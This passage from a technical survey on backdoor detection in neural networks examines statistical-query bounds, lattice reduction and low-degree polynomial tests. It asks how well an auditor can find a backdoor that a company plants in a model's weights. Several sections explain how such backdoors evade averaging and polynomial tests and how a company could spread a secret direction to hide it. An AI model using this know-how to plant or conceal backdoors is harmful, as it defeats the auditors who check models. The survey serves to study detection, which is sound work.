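The bound matters because training resembles a series of statistical queries. Each step of gradient descent averages, over training examples, how changing each weight would affect the error. A procedure that used only such averages, rounded to a limited accuracy, could not install the hard rule in a realistic number of steps. Kaneko argues that installing a rule through labels amounts to learning it. The bound means this argument needs no cryptographic assumption for this class of rules.

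This does not quite prove that the four models had to fail. Ordinary training averages over small batches, and a precise average over a few known examples can contain information about each example. The bound also does not rule out that another method could learn the hard rule at this size.

### Averages over weight vectors

A white-box auditor can apply statistical queries to the model itself. For the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the examples are the hidden units' weight vectors, and the auditor is looking for the thin layers. Each query averages a bounded function of a single weight vector over the whole hidden layer. It could measure, for example, the mean of one weight or the variance along some direction.

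Bruna and colleagues proved an SQ bound for this problem when they introduced continuous learning with errors (LWE). Their proof replaces the correlation of two rules with a correlation of two distributions *P* and *Q*, relative to the ordinary Gaussian distribution *G*:

χ(*P*, *Q*) = average over *x* from *G* of (*P*(*x*)/*G*(*x*) − 1)(*Q*(*x*)/*G*(*x*) − 1).

Each bracket measures how much more or less likely a vector is than under the Gaussian distribution. The correlation is large if *P* and *Q* depart from the Gaussian in the same places. Suppose there are *M* candidate distributions, any two have correlation at most ε, and each has correlation at most δ with itself. If τ² is at least 2ε, an auditor who is almost always right needs at least about *M*τ²/(2δ) queries.

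The same formula applies to detecting a parity. With 40 positions and a tolerance of 0.01, an auditor would need about 55 million queries just to tell whether the labels follow some parity or were set by coin tosses.

For the layers, the candidates are the possible secret directions. Suppose the errors *e* have a width of 0.01 in the earlier example, with 100 dimensions and layers 0.05 apart (γ = 20). In 100 dimensions, we can choose more than 10⁸⁰ directions that are all at least nine degrees apart. By Bruna and colleagues' estimate, the layered distributions for any two of these directions have a correlation below 5 × 10⁻¹³. An auditor whose averages were accurate to one part in a million would therefore need more than 10⁶⁰ queries. Bruna and colleagues put the layers at whole numbers instead of halfway between them, but the same argument applies.

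Bruna and colleagues calculated how far the variance along the secret direction departs from its normal value, and the result shows why averages fail. When γ is 2, the difference is about 0.02%, which a large enough sample would reveal. When γ is 20, it is less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. They used this difference to build a detection method that takes exp(γ²) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. The method beats exhaustive search only when γ grows more slowly than the square root of the dimension, so it has no advantage against the backdoor, which sets γ at twice that square root.

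The bound for layers is one of a family of results on non-Gaussian component analysis, the problem of finding a hidden direction in which data are not Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues developed the approach in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016). They take a one-dimensional distribution whose first *k* moments (the averages of *x*, *x*² and so on up to *xᵏ*) equal those of a Gaussian, and hide it in a random direction. They show that in *d* dimensions an SQ auditor then needs either a query with tolerance of about *d* to the power −*k*/4 or exponentially many queries. With *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 8, that tolerance is about 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants, and reaching it by sampling would take about 10¹⁶ weight vectors.

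Their proof resembles the one for parities. For any fixed query, almost every hidden direction gives nearly the same average as ordinary Gaussian data, so the oracle can reply with the Gaussian average. They also removed a technical condition from the earlier theorems, which gave weak bounds or none when the layers were extremely thin. The bound of Bruna and colleagues has this weakness too, since the number of queries it requires shrinks with the square of the width of the errors.

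The same paper gives a black-box counterpart. Suppose a model's score is the cosine of a large multiple of ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ plus a little noise, where *w* is a secret direction. The score then rises and falls rapidly as an input moves along *w*. An SQ auditor who sees averages over Gaussian inputs needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially accurate ones to predict this score well.

So, without any assumption, a white-box auditor who only averages over the first layer's weight vectors cannot detect the random-feature backdoor at these sizes. This rules out most summary statistics that someone would naturally compute from a layer of weights. The auditor can still compare weight vectors with one another, which this result doesn't cover.

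### Lattice reduction

The best-known way past these bounds is lattice reduction, which finds short vectors in a lattice. Bruna and colleagues use the LLL algorithm, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, to solve the problem when there are no errors at all. For the backdoor, that would mean that ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ is exactly a whole number plus one half for every weight vector *g*, where *s* is the company's secret. In 100 dimensions, the method works as follows:

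1. Take 101 weight vectors. LLL finds whole numbers, not all zero, such that multiplying the vectors by them and adding the results gives a vector *v* that almost vanishes, with a length below 10⁻¹³.
2. Since ⟨*v*, *s*⟩ is the same combination of the values ⟨*g*, *s*⟩, it must be a multiple of one half. But *s* has length 20, so ⟨*v*, *s*⟩ is also smaller than 10⁻¹¹. It must therefore be exactly zero.
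3. This gives one linear equation for *s*. Repeat with new weight vectors until there are 99 independent equations, which determine the direction of *s*.

The auditor needs about 10,000 weight vectors and polynomial time. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that related methods solve some hidden-direction problems with a number of samples proportional to the dimension, however many moments match. SQ algorithms for the same problems need exponentially many queries or a tolerance that shrinks as more moments match. The two results are consistent because LLL works on individual vectors, and no series of averages can reproduce what it does.

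Errors spoil the method, as they spoil Gaussian elimination, because it amplifies them. The first step multiplies any error in ⟨*g*, *s*⟩ by whole numbers that can have thousands of digits. Bruna and colleagues can extend the method to errors that are exponentially small in the dimension, but the errors in the backdoor shrink only as one over a polynomial. An auditor can use smaller multipliers by combining more weight vectors. Lattice cryptographers choose key sizes by answering the same kind of question about how much error such an attack can tolerate at a given size.

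An SQ bound alone is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor resists every efficient auditor. Without errors, averaging over weight vectors still fails, but lattice reduction succeeds in polynomial time. The claim that no efficient auditor can find the layers when there are errors still depends on the assumption about lattice problems.

### What an SQ bound for backdoors would need

Nobody appears to have published an SQ lower bound stated for backdoor detection, so the general question that Srivastava raised is still open. Other recent work proves different kinds of limits. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) bounds the error an auditor can achieve with a training set of a given size, if the data can take only finitely many values. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers patch triggers, which are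 fixed pixel values that force one classification whatever the rest of the image shows. Deciding whether a ReLU network has one is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that most complexity theorists believe is harder than NP, because the auditor must find a patch and also establish that it works on every image. This worst-case result does not show how to produce hard networks.

The theorem of Bruna and colleagues, which predates the random-feature backdoor, already amounts to an SQ bound for that backdoor's first layer. An SQ bound would add little for the backdoor in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, because no test of any kind has more than a small advantage in detecting it.

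A more general theorem would first have to specify what the auditor averages over, which could be inputs or weight vectors but not whole models. If each example were a whole model, a single query could be "does any direction in this model's first layer show thin layers?" Because a query may be arbitrarily hard to compute, the average reply would expose the company at once.

The theorem would also have to account for the network's trained final weights. These depend on all the hidden units together, so an auditor who reads them has more than an average over separate weight vectors. The theorem could leave them out, or assume that the company trained them using only averages. The tolerance should also suit the size of the network. A layer with a million units gives averages accurate to about 0.001, so a bound that held only for much larger errors would be of little use.

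Finally, the theorem has to limit what the auditor learns from many replies together. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) shows that knowing how each query behaves separately isn't enough to determine how many queries the auditor needs. Hwang and Seok consider an auditor who knows that a model is one of 24 possible backdoored models, each with a different working trigger, and who submits candidate triggers and reads the predicted labels. They construct two such families. Each candidate works on the same models in both families, and each query returns each label for the same number of models in both. But to be certain of a working trigger, the auditor needs 4 queries in one family and 7 in the other. With 48 models, the auditor needs 5 and 15, and the gap keeps growing as the number of models increases. In the easier family, each reply can reveal a different binary digit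 of the model's number, while in the harder one an unlucky reply eliminates only one model. Hwang and Seok also trained image classifiers with these behaviors and confirmed the query counts.

Proofs based on pairwise correlations avoid this problem because they bound how many secrets one reply can rule out, whatever the auditor has already learned.

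## Low-degree bounds: limits on auditors who use simple polynomial tests

In a low-degree test, the auditor computes a polynomial of small degree in the weights and compares its value with a threshold. The polynomial can combine entries from many weight vectors. For example, the sum of the squares of all the weights has degree 2, and the product of one entry from each of three weight vectors has degree 3. A statistical query, by contrast, can use any function, but only of a single weight vector at a time.

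### The low-degree advantage

The low-degree advantage measures how much such tests can achieve. Let *Q* be the distribution of honest data and *P* the distribution of altered data. In *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*, Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019) use the form

max over polynomials *f* of degree at most *D* of E_P[*f*] / √(E_Q[*f*²]),

which is the average of *f* on altered data divided by its root mean square on honest data. The polynomial that always equals 1 scores 1, so a value of 1 means that polynomials of this degree are no help. Many papers instead measure how far the average of *f* moves, in honest standard deviations. The two forms are equivalent, because the square of the ratio is one more than the square of the shift. The figures below are shifts, so 0 means no help. Unlike an auditor's advantage, a shift can be much larger than 1.

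The best polynomial is the likelihood ratio (how many times more likely the data are under *P* than under *Q*) with every term of degree above *D* removed. This often makes the low-degree advantage easy to calculate, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

Low-degree polynomials cover many of the tests that an auditor would try first. *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (Brennan, Bresler and colleagues, 2020) lists the method of moments, counts of small patterns in a graph, and most spectral methods, which use the eigenvalues of a matrix. The sum of the *p*-th powers of all the eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree *p* in the matrix's entries, although the largest eigenvalue alone is not a polynomial. If one eigenvalue is 1.2 and a thousand others lie between 0 and 1, the largest contributes more to this sum than all the others together once *p*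 reaches 38. A degree proportional to the logarithm of the matrix's size is often enough, so researchers usually treat degrees slightly above log *n* as a proxy for polynomial time.

### A clique hidden among 10,000 vertices

The planted clique problem, on which the hardness of sparse PCA partly rests, shows how a low-degree bound works. An unaltered graph has *n* vertices, and each pair independently has a 1/2 chance of being connected by an edge. To alter the graph, someone picks *k* vertices at random and adds every missing edge between them, forming a clique. The auditor has to determine whether a graph has been altered.

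With 10,000 vertices, an honest graph has about 25 million edges, with a standard deviation of about 3,535. A clique of 50 vertices contains 1,225 pairs, about half of which already have an edge, so planting it adds about 612 edges, or 0.17 standard deviations. A clique of 300 adds about 22,400 edges, or 6.3 standard deviations. Counting edges can therefore detect the larger clique but is little use for detecting the smaller one.

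An auditor with unlimited time would find either. An honest graph of this size has less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of containing a clique of even 25 vertices, so an auditor who finds one can conclude that the graph is not honest. But there are about 10⁷⁵ sets of 25 vertices to check. In general, this search takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning *n* raised to a power that grows like log *n*.

The auditor could try higher degrees by scoring each pair of vertices 1 if they share an edge and −1 if they don't. Multiplying the three scores within each triple of vertices and adding up the products gives a polynomial of degree 3. Its average over honest graphs is zero, but each triple inside a planted clique adds 1 to that average. The table shows how many standard deviations a planted clique moves such sums for three patterns.

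| Pattern | Clique of 50 | Clique of 100 | Clique of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.17 | 0.70 | 6.3 |
| Triangle | 0.05 | 0.40 | 10.9 |
| Four vertices, all six pairs | 0.01 | 0.19 | 16.2 |

A pattern with *v* vertices moves by roughly (*k*/√*n*)ᵛ, apart from a factor that depends on *v*. Larger patterns therefore help detect the clique if its size *k* is well above √*n*, which is 100 here, and are less useful if *k* is below √*n*.

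A polynomial can also add many patterns together, and the squares of their shifts then add up. For the clique of 50, using every pattern on up to eight vertices still gives a low-degree advantage of only 0.3, even though each set of eight has about 250 million patterns. At ten vertices the advantage passes 1, because the number of patterns grows faster than their shifts shrink, but the test would have to go through about 10³³ sets of ten vertices. According to Brennan and colleagues, polynomials of degree well below (log *n*)² fail for every clique smaller than *n* to the power 1/2 − ε, for any fixed ε > 0.

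The planted clique conjecture is the stronger claim that every polynomial-time algorithm fails when the clique is much smaller than √*n*. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm that succeeds in this range, and that several other restricted families of methods provably fail there.

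Even if the conjecture is true, it gives a weaker form of undetectability than most cryptographic proofs aim for. The version in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) only limits the auditor's advantage to at most one third. A negligible bound would be false, because counting edges already gives an advantage of about 0.07 against the clique of 50, and this advantage shrinks only like *k*²/*n* as the graph grows.

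### How many entries it takes to hide a direction

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues relied on the planted clique conjecture for their sparse PCA backdoor, which gives the hidden units' weight vectors extra variance θ in a secret direction with only *k* non-zero entries. Ding and colleagues calculated the low-degree advantage for this problem directly. With *d* inputs and *N* hidden units, the strength of the signal is

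*s* = θ√(*N*/*d*).

If *s* stays below about 0.58 and the non-zero entries all have the same size and random signs, the low-degree advantage remains bounded up to degree

*D* = *k*²/(*s*²*d*),

as long as *D* is much smaller than *d*. They also found an algorithm that roughly matches this bound. It guesses about *D* of the secret entries and their signs, ignoring logarithmic factors, and checks whether the data vary unusually in the direction they define. The running time is *d* raised to a power proportional to the number of guessed entries.

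With a million inputs, a million hidden units and θ = 0.5, *s* is also 0.5. If the secret direction has 10,000 non-zero entries, *D* is 400, far above the logarithm of a million. With only 100 non-zero entries, *D* is 0.04 and the theorem gives no bound. Under the conditions that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues set, *D* falls towards zero as the network grows, and an auditor can then find the secret entries by comparing variances. To hide the direction, the company has to spread it over many more entries, so its trigger must also change many more parts of the application.

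The bank could also ask for a wider network. If the network has more than four times as many hidden units as inputs, *s* exceeds 1 in this example, and the largest eigenvalue reveals the direction no matter how many nonzero entries the direction has.

A bounded low-degree advantage also need not be small. The secret direction raises the sum of the squared weights by *s*/√2 standard deviations, whatever *k* is. In the example, that is 0.35 standard deviations, which gives the auditor an advantage of about 0.14 from a single model. Over 130 independently trained models, the combined excess would reach four standard deviations, so this backdoor is not computationally undetectable in the strict sense. Where the low-degree bound applies, it suggests only that the auditor cannot bring its error rate on one model close to zero.

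Sparse PCA may be harder than planted clique for sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family of optimisation methods. *The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures* (2017) gives evidence that these algorithms need time exponential in some power of the dimension to find a sparse direction from few samples, whereas searching for a clique takes only quasi-polynomial time. A reduction from planted clique would therefore understate the difficulty of sparse PCA.

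### Near-equivalence with statistical queries

Brennan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, low-degree tests and statistical queries are almost equally powerful, even though low-degree tests can also compare weight vectors with one another. For example, if an SQ auditor succeeds with about a million queries, each as accurate as an average over some number of examples, then a polynomial of degree at most 1,600 also succeeds, using about 480 times as many examples. In many cases, the degree can be much lower.

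The result in the other direction is slightly weaker. If a low-degree polynomial succeeds, then statistical dimension, the standard tool for proving SQ bounds, cannot show that the problem is hard. An SQ auditor might still fail, because statistical dimension can underestimate the number of examples it needs.

The main condition is that no high-degree function of a few examples reveals the alteration. Planted clique violates this condition if the whole graph counts as one example, because the auditor can then ask in one query, "does this graph contain a clique of 50 vertices?" Problems with many weakly informative examples, such as sparse PCA, usually meet the condition once a little noise is added.

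The lattice-based backdoor should also meet the condition for extending SQ bounds to low-degree tests, because a few weight vectors provide almost no evidence of layers in an unknown direction. The SQ bound of Bruna and colleagues would then apply to low-degree tests, including those that compare weight vectors. Lattice reduction is still an exception because it can detect the layers when they have no errors.

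### From polynomials to all efficient algorithms

The bounds on polynomials are theorems, and they need no unproved assumption. To conclude that *every* efficient auditor fails, one also needs the low-degree conjecture, which Samuel Hopkins set out in his 2018 PhD thesis. In its usual form, it has three conditions:

1. The entries of the honest data are independent.
2. Relabelling the vertices does not change the altered distribution.
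3. Random noise replaces a fixed share of the altered data's entries with fresh ones.

The conjecture is that if the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log *n*, no polynomial-time test can detect the alteration with an error rate that tends to zero. A stronger version is that a bound up to degree *D* rules out detection by algorithms that take up to about *nᴰ* steps.

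The noise condition is there because of methods like Gaussian elimination. Buhai and colleagues note that low-degree tests have zero advantage in distinguishing random linear equations with a solution from those without one, even at degrees proportional to *n*, although elimination quickly tells them apart. A little noise defeats ordinary elimination, so researchers hoped it would defeat all algebraic methods of this kind.

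*Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) lists many problems for which the conjecture gave the right threshold, including planted clique, sparse PCA and finding communities in networks. But researchers have refuted both versions of the conjecture. In every counterexample, a fast test succeeds where the low-degree bound predicts failure, so a backdoor with the feature that the test exploits would be easier to detect than the bound suggests.

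### Error-correcting codes

In *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, Holmgren and Wein (2020) used error-correcting codes, which allow a message to be recovered after some of its symbols have changed. One such code lists the values, modulo a prime, of a random polynomial of degree *k* at *n* points. Any *k* + 1 of these values are distributed like independent random numbers, so a test that combines at most *k* + 1 of them cannot distinguish the list from a random one. A decoder given the whole list can still find the polynomial, even if noise has changed a sizable fraction of the values. On a truly random list, it would almost certainly find no polynomial that fits.

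Hopkins also required symmetry, which seems to rule out decoding, because a decoder needs to know which value belongs to which point. Holmgren and Wein avoided this problem by encoding both the point and the value in the digits of a single real number. Shuffling the numbers then doesn't prevent decoding, and noise that replaces some numbers leaves the others intact. They suggested instead adding a little noise to every number, which would destroy the information in the digits.

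A single bit has no room for its own position, so their counterexample for binary data works only without the symmetry condition.

A company could hide a codeword in the last digits of a model's weights, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to put one there, and rounding the weights would erase it. Trained weights also have only part of the symmetry that the conjecture requires. Reordering the hidden units (along with their outgoing weights) does not change what a network computes, but inputs such as income and age are not interchangeable because each has a fixed meaning.

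In 2025, Buhai and colleagues refuted the stronger version of the conjecture with a binary counterexample that has full symmetry. They hid the information that the decoder needs in about log *n* rows of a graph, then shuffled the vertices. An algorithm can try every ordered choice of rows and run the decoder on each. With 10,000 vertices and 13 rows, that is about 10⁵² choices, which is impractical, but the number grows only quasi-polynomially with *n*. The low-degree advantage is zero up to a degree of nearly *n*, so the conjecture implied close to exponential time. Again, someone would have to build the code into the weights deliberately.

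They also built an example that matters more for trained models. The data are *n* × *n* tables of real numbers. The low-degree advantage vanishes up to degree about *n*^(1/3), but the largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two cases in polynomial time, even with noise. The entries of the honest tables are not independent, so the example lies outside the conjecture's conditions. Trained weights are not independent either, since training adjusts them together. A low-degree bound for trained weights might therefore not rule out the largest-eigenvalue test, which is one of the most common spectral tests.

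### A few vectors in the wrong place

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a counterexample that uses no codes. Each honest vector is an ordinary Gaussian vector multiplied by a random number, so the vectors vary a lot in length but are never exactly zero. In the altered data, a small share of the vectors are zero, and the rest offset their effect on the averages.

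With 10,000 dimensions, that share could be 1%. Among 921 vectors, about nine would be zero, and an auditor could find them by looking. Yet the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree that grows as a power of the dimension. Averages of powers depend mainly on the long vectors, so they reveal little about an unusual cluster near zero. The auditor's test still works if someone moves every vector slightly or replaces some of the altered vectors with honest ones.

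In a related version, the unusual vectors all lie along one secret line, and the auditor looks for pairs that are almost parallel.

This counterexample has the feature that seems most likely to appear in trained weights. The weight vectors in a trained layer can differ a lot in length, and a backdoor might use a small group of units with nearly the same weights. Nobody has shown that real backdoors look like this, but checking for such a group takes little compute, since a layer with 10,000 units has only about 50 million pairs to compare.

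This example also falls outside the original conjecture, because the entries of an honest vector share the same random multiplier.

### The polynomial-time version

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refutes the remaining version of the conjecture with a counterexample that meets all three conditions. Mao developed the final construction in discussion with GPT 5.6 and used GPT 6 to speed up the test.

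Each vertex of the altered graph has a hidden string of bits whose length is proportional to log *n*. A fixed set of polynomials of degree *r* turns this string into a longer vector of bits. A random rule, linear in each of its two arguments, combines the vectors of two vertices to decide whether those vertices share an edge. The vectors of any small set of vertices are linearly independent, so any small set of edges is distributed exactly like coin tosses. For any fixed *r* of at least 3, the low-degree advantage is therefore zero up to a degree proportional to (log *n*)^(*r* − 1).

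The test has four steps:

1. Choose some anchor vertices, their number proportional to log *n*, and about √*n* other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, write down a 1 or a 0 for each anchor, according to whether an edge connects them.
3. Multiply together every small group of these bits and put the products in a column.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether the columns are linearly dependent modulo 2.

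In an honest graph, the columns are almost certainly linearly independent. In the altered graph, each bit is a polynomial of degree at most *r* in the vertex's hidden point, so a product of up to *t* bits is a polynomial of degree at most *rt*. The space of such polynomials has fewer dimensions than there are columns, so the columns must be linearly dependent.

The test still works under noise because each column depends on few edges. With 60 anchors and noise on 1% of edges, about 55% of the columns are unchanged, since 0.99⁶⁰ is about 0.55. Mao proves that, if the noise rate is a small enough constant, the unchanged columns alone are dependent as *n* grows. The conjecture would have ruled out every polynomial-time test, but this one runs in time proportional to the size of the graph.

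Trained weights are unlikely to follow hidden polynomials modulo 2, and neither the sparse PCA backdoor nor the layered one is known to have such structure. But the result means that an auditor's opponent can no longer argue that noise always makes algebraic tests useless. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains easy to detect after noise, but nobody has yet found a natural condition that does this.

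### What a low-degree bound still proves

Without the conjecture, a low-degree bound does not rule out every test based on low-degree polynomials, as Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*. The bound compares a polynomial's average on honest data with its average on altered data, and these can be equal even when the polynomial takes different values. For example, suppose a polynomial equals 1 or −1 with equal probability on honest data. On altered data, it is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability. Its average is 0 and its variance is 1 on both, but the auditor can tell which data they have from a single value.

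Hsieh and colleagues proved what follows in three settings, after some noise:

- For lists of bits whose order doesn't matter, a vanishing low-degree advantage means that no test works, even with unlimited computing power.
- For lists of Gaussian numbers, it rules out any test based on symmetric polynomials of degree up to about log *n*/log log *n*, if the advantage vanishes quickly enough.
- For symmetric tables of Gaussian numbers, it rules out any test based on the count of one fixed pattern, such as triangles.

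The result for lists of bits is so strong because, when the order of the bits doesn't matter, the auditor has only the number of ones to examine.

The result for tables applies to a form of sparse PCA in which the auditor sees one noisy table instead of many weight vectors. With 100,000 rows and a secret direction that has 100 non-zero entries, an auditor with unlimited time needs a signal strength of about 10, while known efficient algorithms need about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a strength of about 32, the theorem implies that counting triangles, or any other fixed pattern, fails. The theorem does not cover tests that use the largest eigenvalue, which would require patterns whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of rows.

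Chen and Li proved a stronger result for sparse random graphs, where the average number of edges per vertex is constant. If the hidden pattern is sufficiently tree-like and the low-degree advantage vanishes, no test of any kind can detect the pattern after noise is added. The pattern need not be tree-like if that average is at most one. In denser graphs, some condition on the pattern is necessary, because Chen and Li also construct patterns that low-degree polynomials miss but an auditor with unlimited time can detect.

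These theorems are strongest for problems where computing power makes no difference. The sparse PCA backdoor belongs to the harder class, in which an auditor with unlimited time would succeed, and the rigorous results for that class rule out only particular tests. Researchers still use the conjecture as a guide for such problems. For example, *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (Yu, 2026) relies on it to argue that a new algorithm for proving that random ranking constraints conflict is close to the best possible.

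Proving a low-degree bound for an ordinary trained model would be even harder, because the calculation requires the averages of polynomials over honest models. These averages are easy to work out for a layer of independent Gaussian numbers, but nobody has a formula for them after realistic training. The bank could train honest models and estimate the averages, but only for the polynomials it thought to try. A model with a million weights has about 500 billion pairwise products of weights, far more than the number of honest models anyone could train.
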